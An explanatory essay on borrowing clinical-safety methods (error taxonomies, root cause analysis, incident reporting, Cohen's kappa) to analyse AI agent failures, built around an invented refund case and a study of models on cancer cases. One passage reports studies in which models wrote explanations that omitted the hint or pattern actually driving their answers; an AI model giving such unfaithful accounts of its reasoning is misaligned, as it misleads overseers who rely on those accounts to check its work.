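# Analysing AI model errors with methods from clinical safety

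## What do hospitals and AI developers each do after an error?

Clinical safety is the study of how medical care, rather than disease, harms patients and how hospitals can prevent that harm. Hospitals have three established ways of learning from an error: they classify the reasoning that went wrong, investigate the event, and collect reports from staff. AI developers face a similar task when a chatbot gives a false answer or when an agent (a model that uses software tools to complete a task in many steps) takes the wrong action. They usually use a simpler method, in which they read a sample of failures, group them, count the failures in each group, and fix the largest group.

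Clinical methods could be useful to AI developers because they cover factors such as procedures and supervision, which a count of failures leaves out. But some of these methods have critics within medicine. *Root Cause Analysis*, an introductory guide for clinicians from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), concedes that few data support the effectiveness of this method, the best-known kind of investigation. The central question is therefore which parts of clinical practice are worth borrowing, given their known faults.

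### Error, failure, incident and near miss

The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defines an error as either a failure to carry out a sound plan correctly or the use of a plan that was wrong for its purpose. A nurse who picks up the wrong syringe makes an error of execution, while giving the right treatment for a disease the patient does not have is an error of planning.

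A failure is a model output or agent run that does not do what the task required, whether or not anyone is harmed. Engineers already distinguish failures from errors. *Fault, error, and failure* (Bakhtiari, 2025) describes a sequence in which a dormant defect produces an internal error, which becomes a failure once someone can observe it from outside the system. An agent that misreads a date, notices two steps later and still books the right train has made an error without failing.

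Judging whether an agent failed requires checking more than its own account. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes an agent's trace from the outcome. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and observations. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The verdict also depends on who wrote the requirement. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure.

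An incident is an event in which a failure causes harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. In a hospital example from AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a nurse hands a patient his roommate's pills, and the patient recognises that they are not his and alerts her. A confused patient might have swallowed them, though the nurse's error would have been the same.

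Other writers draw these distinctions differently, which matters when comparing figures. Bakhtiari calls an event that reaches a person an "incident" if it does no harm and an "accident" if it does. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, follows the World Health Organization in treating a near miss as one kind of incident. Definitions vary for AI too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly did harm. Counts based on these two definitions could therefore differ for the same year.

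### Active failures, latent conditions and Swiss cheese

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasted two ways of explaining an accident. Investigators who take the person approach look for a careless or ignorant individual, and respond with retraining, discipline and more written procedures. Those who take the system approach assume that people will make errors, and ask why the defences around them failed. Reason argued that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people, so replacing the person leaves the cause in place.

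Reason used "active failure" for the unsafe act closest in time to the harm. Here "failure" means an act, whereas a model's failure is a result. A latent condition is an earlier weakness in design or organisation that makes active failures more likely or more harmful. Some latent conditions, such as fatigue and understaffing, push people towards error. Others weaken the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts any more. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, though not necessarily bad decisions. They can lie dormant for years, but staff can find and repair them before anything happens, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes: swatting them one by one works less well than draining the swamp of latent conditions where they breed. The broader term "contributing factor"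 covers anything that made a failure more likely or worse, and an incident usually has several.

A hospital has many layers of defence, including alarms, checks by colleagues and written rules. Reason's best-known image shows each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters, but a hazard causes harm when the holes in many slices briefly line up and it passes through them all.

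Chassin and Becher (2002), in *The Wrong Patient*, analysed a case of this kind. A 67-year-old woman, whom they call Joan Morris, was in a teaching hospital for imaging of the blood vessels in her brain. On the morning she was due to go home, staff took her to the cardiac laboratory and began an invasive test of her heart's electrical system that was meant for a 77-year-old, whom they call Jane Morrison. A laboratory nurse had telephoned for "patient Morrison", giving no other detail, and somebody wrongly told her that the patient had moved to Morris's floor. The nurse who fetched Morris found no order for the test in her chart and assumed that someone had arranged it. Morris objected that she knew nothing about it. The senior cardiologist spoke to her without realising that she was not the woman he had met the night before. A junior neurosurgeon came to ask why his patient was there, and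 left assuming that his superior had ordered the test. Then the charge nurse noticed that Morris's name was not on the morning's list. She told the doctor performing the test, who replied that this was their patient, and she did not press him because the procedure had reached a demanding point. About an hour into the procedure, the team learned of the mistake when another doctor called. They stopped, and Morris went home the next day.

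Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 distinct errors, none of which could have caused the event alone. A few latent conditions contributed to these errors. The hospital had no standard protocol for verifying identity, and the laboratory's computer could not exchange data with the main system. Staff had also grown so used to missing information that they saw an absent consent form or a puzzled patient as normal. Chassin and Becher call this a "culture of low expectations".

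The Morris case only partly fits the Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* sets out the usual reading, in which the holes open and close at random and align by chance. In the Morris case, one habit of mind opened several holes at once. The same caution applies when AI developers use the Swiss cheese model. Anthropic uses it to argue for combining automated tests, monitoring of live use and human review, so that one layer catches what another misses. This works to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

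### The clinical tools

A cognitive-error taxonomy is a fixed list of ways in which reasoning goes wrong. AHRQ's *Glossary* has entries for anchoring error (clinging to a first impression despite later evidence) and availability bias (judging a diagnosis likely because similar cases come easily to mind). Another familiar category is premature closure, in which the doctor finds one plausible diagnosis and stops looking. Someone reviewing a missed diagnosis picks the label that fits. A shared list lets reviewers in different hospitals compare their cases, but because it is written in advance, a reviewer may distort a case to fit it.

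Root cause analysis (RCA) is a structured investigation in which a team reconstructs an event, finds contributing factors and recommends remedies. Hospitals adopted it from the study of industrial accidents. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it since 1997 for serious events such as surgery on the wrong site. Many people in the field dislike the name because, if an accident needs several weaknesses to coincide, calling one of them the root cause draws attention away from the rest. A proposal cited in AHRQ's guide would call it "systems analysis" instead. Investigators also know the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Chassin and Becher admit that their own analysis is open to this bias.

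Hospital incident reporting systems collect staff accounts of harmful events and near misses so that someone can look for patterns that no single ward would see. They depend on staff being willing to report, and *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, a review of practice in the English health service, lists lack of time, a culture of blame and lack of feedback among the barriers. The resulting numbers are hard to trust. Chassin and Becher found 17 reports of invasive procedures on the wrong patient over seven years in a voluntary national database, while New York State alone, where reporting was mandatory, had received 27 in less than four years. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

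### The usual practice with models

AI developers review errors through a process they call error analysis. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) write that a team first gathers representative traces, and a person reads them and writes open-ended notes on what went wrong. The team turns these notes into categories only afterwards. An account of Husain's method in the series How I AI suggests taking a random sample of about 100 traces and writing one plain sentence about each. The reader stops at the earliest failure likely to have caused later ones, so that its consequences don't inflate the count. The team then groups and counts the notes.

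Developers use the count to decide what to work on. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng gives the example of an agent that writes research reports by composing search queries, running the search, choosing sources and drafting the text. Any of these steps could cause a poor report. Ng advises reading the traces behind a set of poor reports, finding the step that most often did much worse than a person would have, and improving that one. Counting can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. When the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed the transcripts of its own agent tests, it found two agents that called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they had been instructed to call one every turn.

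A clinical taxonomy is drawn up in advance, whereas *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls it a common mistake to write the marking scheme before looking at any data. Developers also approach causes differently from hospitals. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's guide, tells readers to set root causes aside and look for patterns they can observe. This is a sensible way to choose priorities, and it is quick. A developer can get through a hundred traces in a few hours, while a hospital may spend weeks on one event. But a team that knows its most common failure still has to find out why it happens before it can choose a repair.

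Reading traces can also show whether the model failed at all. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the tasks and grading, which included rejecting "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent, the model scored 95%.

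### Measuring whether two readers agree

Both fields depend on people reading records and labelling them, and readers disagree. AHRQ reports that even highly trained reviewers of patient charts usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event (an injury from medical care) occurred. AI developers face the same difficulty when two engineers sort the same traces, or when they check whether an LLM judge (a language model that grades or labels another model's output) matches a human expert.

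The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two readers agree. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and disagree on the other 3, so observed agreement is 17 out of 20, or 0.85. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135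 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, for a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69, which means the doctors disagree about 31% as often as they would by chance.

Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when one label is rare. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to medical records and reached 97% agreement on one item, but their kappa (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) was 0.027. Nearly every rating on that item was the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Two engineers looking for a failure that appears in one trace in fifty can expect a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa.

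### An invented failure: the wrong refund

The following case is invented, though its tools resemble those in a sample test that Anthropic prints for a customer-service agent.

An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In April, a customer buys headphones for $80, opens the box, returns them within the permitted time and asks for a refund. Under the shop's standing instructions, the agent must verify the customer, pay what the refund policy allows and confirm the payment in writing. It has tools to check identity and orders, search and open the shop's policy documents, issue refunds and send messages. It may read all the policy documents but may not change them. It may pay up to $100 without human approval, and it can pass any case to a member of staff.

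Until 1 March the shop kept back 20% of the price of opened goods. Since then it has refunded them in full. Staff added the new policy to the document store on that day and left the old one there, with nothing on it to show that it had lapsed. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent verifies the customer and finds the order.
2. It searches the policy documents for the rule on opened goods. The search returns two titles with their dates, the older document first.
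3. It opens the older document and reads that the shop deducts 20%. It never opens the newer one.
4. It works out the refund as $80 − $16 = $64.
5. It issues a refund of $64. The refund tool checks only that the sum does not exceed $100, so the payment goes through.
6. It writes to the customer that $64 is the full amount due under the shop's policy.

The customer should have received $80 but is $16 short. Two days later the customer complains, and an employee opens the trace, sees which document the agent used and pays the difference. The run was a failure, and because it cost the customer money, it was also a small incident. If an employee had stopped the payment at step 5, it would have been a near miss.

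The shop still has the full trace and a copy of the document store as it stood that day. The trace shows that the agent had both titles available at step 2, but not why the old policy was still in the document store seven weeks after it lapsed.

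## Do the clinical categories of thinking error fit AI models?

Researchers have drawn up several lists of thinking errors in medicine. Some sort errors by the kind of mental act that went wrong, others by the bias behind it or by the stage of care at which a diagnosis failed. The same failure can get a different label in each list, and each label suggests a different fix, so a developer who borrows a list should know how it sorts errors.

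### The main clinical schemes

Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, divided errors into slips and lapses, which are errors of execution, and mistakes, which are errors of planning. A doctor who clicks on the wrong drug in a menu makes a slip, because she did not intend that action. A doctor who forgets to stop a drug after an abnormal blood test has a lapse, which is a failure of memory.

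He combined these categories with three levels of control described by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, where people perform practised actions with little attention. At the rule level, people recognise a familiar situation and apply a learned rule. A rule-based mistake means applying a bad rule, or misapplying or overlooking a good one. At the knowledge level, no familiar rule fits, so people have to work out what to do, and gaps in what they know lead to mistakes. Hospital researchers still use this framework. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort clinicians' explanations of why they entered a wrong order and then quickly cancelled it.

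Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, included causes other than the doctor's thinking. They studied 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine, found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and classified the causes as no-fault, system or cognitive. In seven cases they found only no-fault causes, such as a disease with misleading signs or symptoms. In the other 93 they found 548 system or cognitive factors, or 5.9 per case. System factors, such as poor procedures and communication, contributed to 65% of the 100 cases and cognitive factors to 74%, so nearly half of the cases had both. The most common single cause was premature closure.

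The best-known list of biases in medicine comes from the emergency physician Pat Croskerry. He drew on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and traced many diagnostic errors to intuitive shortcuts that the doctor never checks. Besides anchoring, availability bias and premature closure, his categories include confirmation bias (giving weight mainly to evidence that supports a favoured diagnosis) and search satisficing (ending the search once one plausible explanation turns up). The categories overlap, since a doctor who stops at the first plausible diagnosis has arguably committed both search satisficing and premature closure.

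Researchers also disagree widely about how common these biases are. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reviewed 20 studies of physicians and rated 12 as low quality. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%.

The DEER (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research) taxonomy classifies diagnostic errors by where in the process they occurred: access to care, history-taking, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral or follow-up. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, applied it to 583 errors that physicians reported in surveys.

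A reviewer can record the stage at which an error occurred separately from its cause. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of closed malpractice claims, reports both for 181 errors. The most common breakdowns by stage were failure to order the right test (55% of errors) and lack of a proper follow-up plan (45%). Contributing factors included failures of judgement (79%), vigilance or memory (59%) and knowledge (48%). The typical error had three breakdowns and three contributing factors, so a scheme that allowed only one label per case would have lost most of this information.

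### Coding the wrong refund

In Reason's scheme, the refund failure was a rule-based mistake. The agent carried out its plan correctly, which rules out a slip or a lapse, but the plan was wrong because it relied on an expired rule.

The same failure counts as search satisficing on Croskerry's list, because the agent stopped looking after it found an answer in the first document it opened. A coder could also justify labelling it premature closure. DEER was not designed for refunds, but its nearest category would be a test that nobody ordered, because the agent never opened the newer document.

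Someone who reads "rule-based mistake" will probably look at the document store, where staff should have removed or marked the old policy, while someone who reads "search satisficing" will look at the agent and might instruct it to open every matching document before it pays. Both labels describe the six steps accurately but don't explain why the agent stopped after one document. A developer needs to know this before choosing between the repairs.

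### OncoRounds: 32 models and 20 cancer cases

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) applied Croskerry's categories to AI models on a large scale. Its test, OncoRounds, consists of 20 invented cases of serious blood disease, nearly all cancers and many relapsed or resistant to treatment. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch to reduce the risk that they had appeared in the models' training data, and other specialists reviewed them.

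Each case has three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. The model receives a short description of the patient. At each turn it either requests one piece of information, such as a blood count or a scan, or answers with a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. Some results become available only in later rounds, as they would in a hospital. Five copies of a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then compare the answer with the specialists' reference answer and vote on whether each part is correct, partially correct or incorrect. The overall score is the average of the scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment.

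The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.2%. Every model scored lowest on listing alternative diagnoses, where the average was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues describe 68% as a ceiling that larger models alone are unlikely to exceed. But the newest models they tested date from February 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models also tended to score higher within the study.

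The best predictor of a model's score was the share of available information it requested (R = 0.69, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Models obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that often decide treatment became available. On average they made 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the last. The correlation does not prove that requesting more would have raised the scores, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers. Braitsch and colleagues report no comparison in which the models received all the information at once, which would have helped separate these two abilities.

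The researchers then looked for thinking errors in the written reasoning of the 17 models that disclosed it in full. This gave 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's reasoning on one case in one round. They recorded 93 errors across 89 (8.8%) of the evaluations. Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common. Half of the errors came from three models: GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 Next 80B and Kimi K2 Thinking.

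The abstract calls these three categories the "dominant failure modes", which overstates what the labels cover. The researchers left out incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses because other parts of the study already measured them. Across all 32 models, 58% of final-round diagnoses were less than fully correct, but fewer than one evaluation in ten was coded as containing a thinking error. Most of the failures therefore have no label from Croskerry's list. The clearest evidence that models gathered too little information comes from counting their requests, which doesn't require a theory of bias.

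The abstract also states that the quality of the models' reasoning "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results section reports that models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (R = 0.56). The researchers scored the reasoning out of 10 with a rubric designed for trainee doctors' notes. The relationship is loose. GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.90 for reasoning and was 56.4% accurate, whereas MiniMax M2.1 scored 7.82 and was 66.3% accurate. Because 91% of all evaluations passed the rubric's threshold for high quality, a good score is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

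### Who applied the labels

Claude Opus 4.6 coded the errors in every tested model's reasoning, including its own. It had the highest accuracy of the models tested, and it found two errors in its own 60 evaluations. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 of the 1,008 evaluations. At an error rate of 8.8%, such a sample would contain only four or five errors, too few to judge how reliably Claude told one bias from another. The paper reports no measure of agreement for the error labels. Its Cohen's kappa of 0.804 measures how well GPT-5 Mini agreed with a haematologist on whether answers were correct.

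Published examples of the coding give reason for doubt. In one case, a 70-year-old man has a new dark lump on his ankle, and the right first-round answer is a relapsed cancer of the blood or lymph system. Three models fixed on Kaposi sarcoma, a different cancer that often affects people with weakened immunity. The coder wrote in its notes that all three had anchored on this diagnosis, but it classified Claude Sonnet 4.6's error as anchoring, Claude Opus 4.6's as premature closure and Kimi K2 Thinking's as availability bias. Human experts do little better, since they seldom agree on which bias a case shows.

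The coder also knew the right answers. According to the paper's methods, the coder judged each error by what the model could have known at the time, but it repeatedly cited the reference diagnosis in its notes. It faulted Claude Sonnet 4.6 for misreading two medicines the man was taking because of a transplant, although the test withheld his detailed treatment history until the third round.

In another case, MiniMax M2.5 diagnosed a bone-marrow cancer but missed a second disease. The coder recorded that problems with the test's interface had prevented the model from retrieving the bone-marrow results. The coder then labelled the reasoning as search satisficing because the model had not followed up abnormalities in those results. A developer who trusted this label would try to make the model follow up more abnormalities, even though the interface was at least partly at fault.

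### From a shared label to a shared mechanism

Labelled this way, the models' errors resemble those of inexperienced doctors, so Braitsch and colleagues suggest that both may result from learning mainly from complete cases, in which somebody else has already gathered the facts. However, they did not test any doctors on OncoRounds, so they based the comparison on earlier descriptions of how novices think.

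Braitsch and colleagues' main numerical evidence for anchoring can also be read another way. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 were still not fully correct in the third round. But the correct answer became more specific from round to round, so a model could miss it in the third round without having anchored. In one case, the correct first answer was a bone-marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome. By the third round it was acute myeloid leukaemia, and full credit required the exact subtype, the genetic findings and the risk group. Twenty-six of the 29 models that began with a correct answer lost full credit. Braitsch and colleagues note that these models had properly changed their diagnosis to leukaemia but left out some of the detail. The models had not anchored in the usual sense, because they changed their diagnosis when the evidence changed.

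Some models may have stopped requesting information because of how they interpreted the task. GLM 4.7's reasoning in one case, which the coder labelled search satisficing, listed the patient's treatment history as still needed. It then noted that the final-round instructions called for a definitive diagnosis, and concluded that it should probably just answer. A summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on a different case describes the model considering whether the option to request genetic results was a trap, and concluding that it had to answer. A doctor who stops looking because she feels satisfied would get the same label as a model that stops because it interprets the rules as requiring an answer, even though rewording the instructions might help the model but would not help the doctor.

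Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make this objection in general terms. A clinician's errors depend on fatigue, burnout and recent experience, whereas a model's errors come from a statistical process that generates text. A doctor anchors by fixating on a first impression, while a model may do something similar because of the content and order of its prompt. But they also suggest that the mechanisms might be related, since a model trained on human writing could absorb the habits of reasoning that mislead people.

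To find out whether a model can catch a doctor's errors, they recommend comparing which cases each gets wrong, which doesn't require deciding whether either was anchoring. In their invented example, a hospital gives the same 1,000 cases to clinicians and to a model. The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of them and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.7%, of the cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the model is a weaker safeguard than it would be if its errors were independent of the clinicians'.

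#### Inducing a bias on purpose

Experiments can give better evidence about causes than labels applied to errors afterwards. The experimenter adds or moves something that should not affect the answer to a question, then measures whether the answer changes. Schmidgall and colleagues, whose work Braitsch and colleagues cite, tested medical models this way and found that prompts designed to trigger cognitive biases lowered diagnostic accuracy, by amounts that varied between model families. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy shifted when researchers reordered the same clinical information. They also describe a trial in which a model gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing a clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

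These results show that a model's answer can depend on order or suggestion. That justifies calling the behaviour anchoring in a loose sense, and it gives a developer something to change. In the refund case, the developer could reverse the order of the two policy titles. But experiments that produce a bias under artificial conditions, whether in models or doctors, do not show how often that bias causes failures in ordinary use.

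#### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Coders of OncoRounds-style data rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and there is good evidence that it is sometimes unfaithful. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

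Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but the problem affects any classification based on written reasoning. Suppose the refund agent had written that the first document answered the question and that it needed nothing more. A coder would have confidently recorded search satisficing. But the agent might have opened that document because it came first in the list, and written the justification afterwards. Some developers also withhold the original reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, provides a summary written by a smaller model, which is one step further removed from the computation.

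Doctors' accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable, but asking them soon after an error can correct a wrong guess about its cause. When hospitals introduced electronic ordering, researchers assumed that doctors who ordered a drug for the wrong patient had clicked on a neighbouring name in the list. Spector and colleagues describe a method that detects when a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes and re-enters it for another patient within the next ten. An interviewer then telephones the clinician within hours. In these interviews, 10.6% of the wrong-patient errors were attributed to misplaced clicks and 80.6% to interruptions. Nobody could have distinguished these causes from the computer log alone. A developer can also ask a model why it made an error, but the answer is more generated text, with the same doubts about its faithfulness.

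#### Labels as descriptions

Defenders of the labels can reply that the labels need not imply anything about a mind. Doctors used the word "fever" for high temperature long before they knew what caused it, and the word still helps them sort patients and decide what to investigate. Similarly, "search satisficing" can mean only that a model stopped after finding one plausible answer while relevant information remained available. A reviewer can check this from the recorded actions, whatever reasons the model gave.

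This reply works better for some categories than others. The table shows what a trace can establish about each of the five biases in the OncoRounds coding.

| Label | Meaning in OncoRounds | What a trace can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Search satisficing | Ending the search after one plausible explanation | Whether the model made further requests, and what it could still have requested |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately | Which available checks the model skipped |
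| Anchoring | Keeping to a first impression despite contrary information | Whether contrary information reached the model and its answer stayed the same |
| Confirmation bias | Attending selectively to supporting evidence | Which findings the written reasoning omits, though the model may still have used them |
| Availability bias | Giving too much weight to diagnoses that come easily to mind | Very little, since the definition concerns recall; an experiment would have to vary what the model saw earlier |

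The first three labels can serve as descriptions if coders define them by actions and keep them distinct. Coders can treat slips the same way. For example, an agent that writes "refund $80" in its plan and then enters $64 has made an observable error of execution. Availability bias, however, is a hypothesis about a cause, and a single trace doesn't give a coder enough evidence to assign it.

### Missing knowledge or biased reasoning?

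Some researchers in medical education doubt that biases cause most diagnostic errors even in doctors. They accept that experimenters can induce a bias, for example by showing doctors a case that resembles a later one but has a different diagnosis, but object that this does not show how many errors in practice arise that way. In several experiments, doctors told to be thorough were no more accurate than those told to hurry, although slowing down should help if hasty intuition were the main cause of errors. Teaching trainees to recognise biases did not reduce their errors in the few trials that measured its effect. In a study that compared two checklists, a list of questions about biased thinking brought no significant benefit, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case at hand improved accuracy.

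These critics conclude that doctors often err because they lack the relevant knowledge or fail to recall it. Having doctors review the findings and look for evidence against their first diagnosis has had small but fairly consistent benefits, mostly for those who knew enough to solve the case. The critics do not deny that biases contribute, and existing studies cannot show precisely how much each cause matters. Graber and colleagues found that faulty knowledge was uncommon, whereas the reviewers of malpractice claims found that it contributed to 48% of errors. The two studies used different kinds of cases and different categories, and the malpractice reviewers knew the outcome of each lawsuit.

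Braitsch and colleagues take the opposite view for AI models, arguing that the main problem is a failure to seek information, since leading models already score above 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. But a general exam is weak evidence about knowledge of relapsed leukaemia. Several models in OncoRounds lost credit because they used an older system for naming leukaemias instead of the 2022 classification that the reference answer required. This could be a gap in knowledge or a habit of wording, and it does not look like anchoring. Seeking the right information also requires knowledge, because a model that lacks the information that a certain genetic change alters the treatment has no basis for requesting the test for it.

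In other examples the model clearly had the knowledge. In the case of a young woman with lymphoma, GPT-OSS 20B wrote that it needed a test for particular genetic rearrangements and that a positive result would call for more intensive treatment. It then noted that it did not have the result, wrongly assumed that the rearrangements were absent, and recommended the standard treatment. Premature closure is a fair description of this error, and teaching the model more about lymphoma would probably not have prevented it.

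The dispute is easier to settle for a model than for a doctor, because a developer can ask the model separately whether it knows the fact, or put the fact into its prompt and see whether the answer improves. If the model cannot state the fact, the fix is better training data or reference documents. If it can state the fact but did not use it, the developer should look at the instructions, the tools and how the model was trained to decide when to stop. The refund agent could not have known from its training that the shop had changed its policy in March, and it also failed to open the document that contained this information. Deleting the old policy would fix the missing knowledge in this case, but the agent might still stop too early when two current documents apply.

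The medical evidence also suggests caution about simply warning a model against bias. A more elaborate method has had some success. Braitsch and colleagues report that Ke and colleagues had several copies of a model discuss difficult cases, with one playing devil's advocate, and that accuracy rose from 0% to 76%. Every initial diagnosis in that comparison was wrong, so the experiment could not show how often such a discussion would lead a model to abandon a correct diagnosis.

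### Treating AI faults as diseases

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) goes beyond thinking errors and proposes a complete medical framework for AI faults, with symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and follow-up. Its prototype manual, DSA-1, is modelled on the handbook psychiatrists use to classify mental disorders and contains 45 "disorders" in nine chapters. The manual divides what people loosely call hallucination into several conditions, including errors of memory, misread prompts and poor retrieval of documents. Each disorder has diagnostic criteria, suggested treatments and an expected outcome.

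Error analysis, by contrast, begins with the traces of one product, and a team can drop a category as soon as it stops being useful. DSA-1 offers a fixed vocabulary for all AI systems, which could allow different organisations to compare their failures. A diagnosis is also supposed to identify an underlying condition and point to a treatment. The wrong refund might count as a retrieval disorder, but that name would add nothing to what the trace shows, and it would draw attention away from the staff who left the old policy in place.

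The manual is also at an early stage. Its developers compiled it from public incident reports, academic papers and news coverage, without formal agreement among experts. They used language models to help write the drafts. They acknowledge that some entries do not yet separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria. They have not yet tested whether different people reach the same diagnosis, though they recommend measuring this with Cohen's kappa.

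## How would a root cause analysis of a model failure be carried out?

A label such as "search satisficing" describes what the refund agent did, but it doesn't explain why an expired policy was still in the document store. An RCA could explain that, although hospitals' experience shows that it is easy to stop the analysis too early.

*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses a kidney transplant in which the surgeon asked for 3,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and the anaesthesiologist gave 30,000 by mistake. The patient bled heavily and lost the new kidney. The surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained that the anaesthesiologist was incompetent, and the hospital dismissed him. The investigators who carried out the root cause analysis blamed only the anaesthesiologist, and nobody changed anything that might stop another doctor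 from making the same error. Peerally and Dixon-Woods attribute such results partly to hospitals investigating themselves, using local teams that defer to senior doctors and lack training in safety science.

Reformers have tried to repair the method. In the United States, the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) set out a stricter procedure. The name (read as "RCA squared") stands for "root cause analysis and action", because the Foundation considers an investigation wasted if no tested change follows. The London Protocol, first published in 2004, builds on Reason's account of accidents. Its new edition, *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024), repeats the common objection to the term "root cause" and treats an incident as a way to learn about the whole system of care.

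Vincent and colleagues think hospitals investigate too many events too superficially, and so produce repetitive reports with more recommendations than anyone can carry out. They want fewer, deeper investigations and joint reviews of similar incidents. NHS England's 2022 Patient Safety Incident Response Framework encourages these joint reviews.

### Choosing events and a team

Most hospitals decide what to investigate by how badly a patient was hurt. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends using risk instead. One person rates each event's severity, from minor to catastrophic, and its probability, from remote to frequent. A matrix converts the two ratings into a score from 1 to 3, and a score of 3 requires a root cause analysis. If the event could plausibly have turned out worse than it did, the severity rating is based on that worse outcome. In the Foundation's fictional example,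 a patient takes an ordinary oxygen cylinder into an MRI room, and the magnet pulls it through the air so that it narrowly misses a technician. Nobody is hurt, but the cylinder could have killed someone, so the event scores 3 even though the hospital expects one like it only every two to five years.

The wrong refund would score 1, because under the matrix, financial damage below $10,000 is minor, and minor events score 1 however often they occur. But a developer has reason to count how often a small failure happens before dismissing it. Every copy of an agent runs on the same model, instructions and tools, so a flaw in any of them can affect every customer. Suppose the shop searches its records and finds that the agent has handled 50 refunds for opened goods since 1 March and wrongly deducted 20% in 14 of them. A developer who borrowed the matrix would do better to rate severity by the total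 harm across all runs than by the harm in one.

Even 14 small underpayments might justify only a short review. Vincent and colleagues say a team can use their approach in a five- or ten-minute discussion to name the main problems and contributing factors. The full procedure would suit a more expensive failure, but the refund is simple enough to show how each step works.

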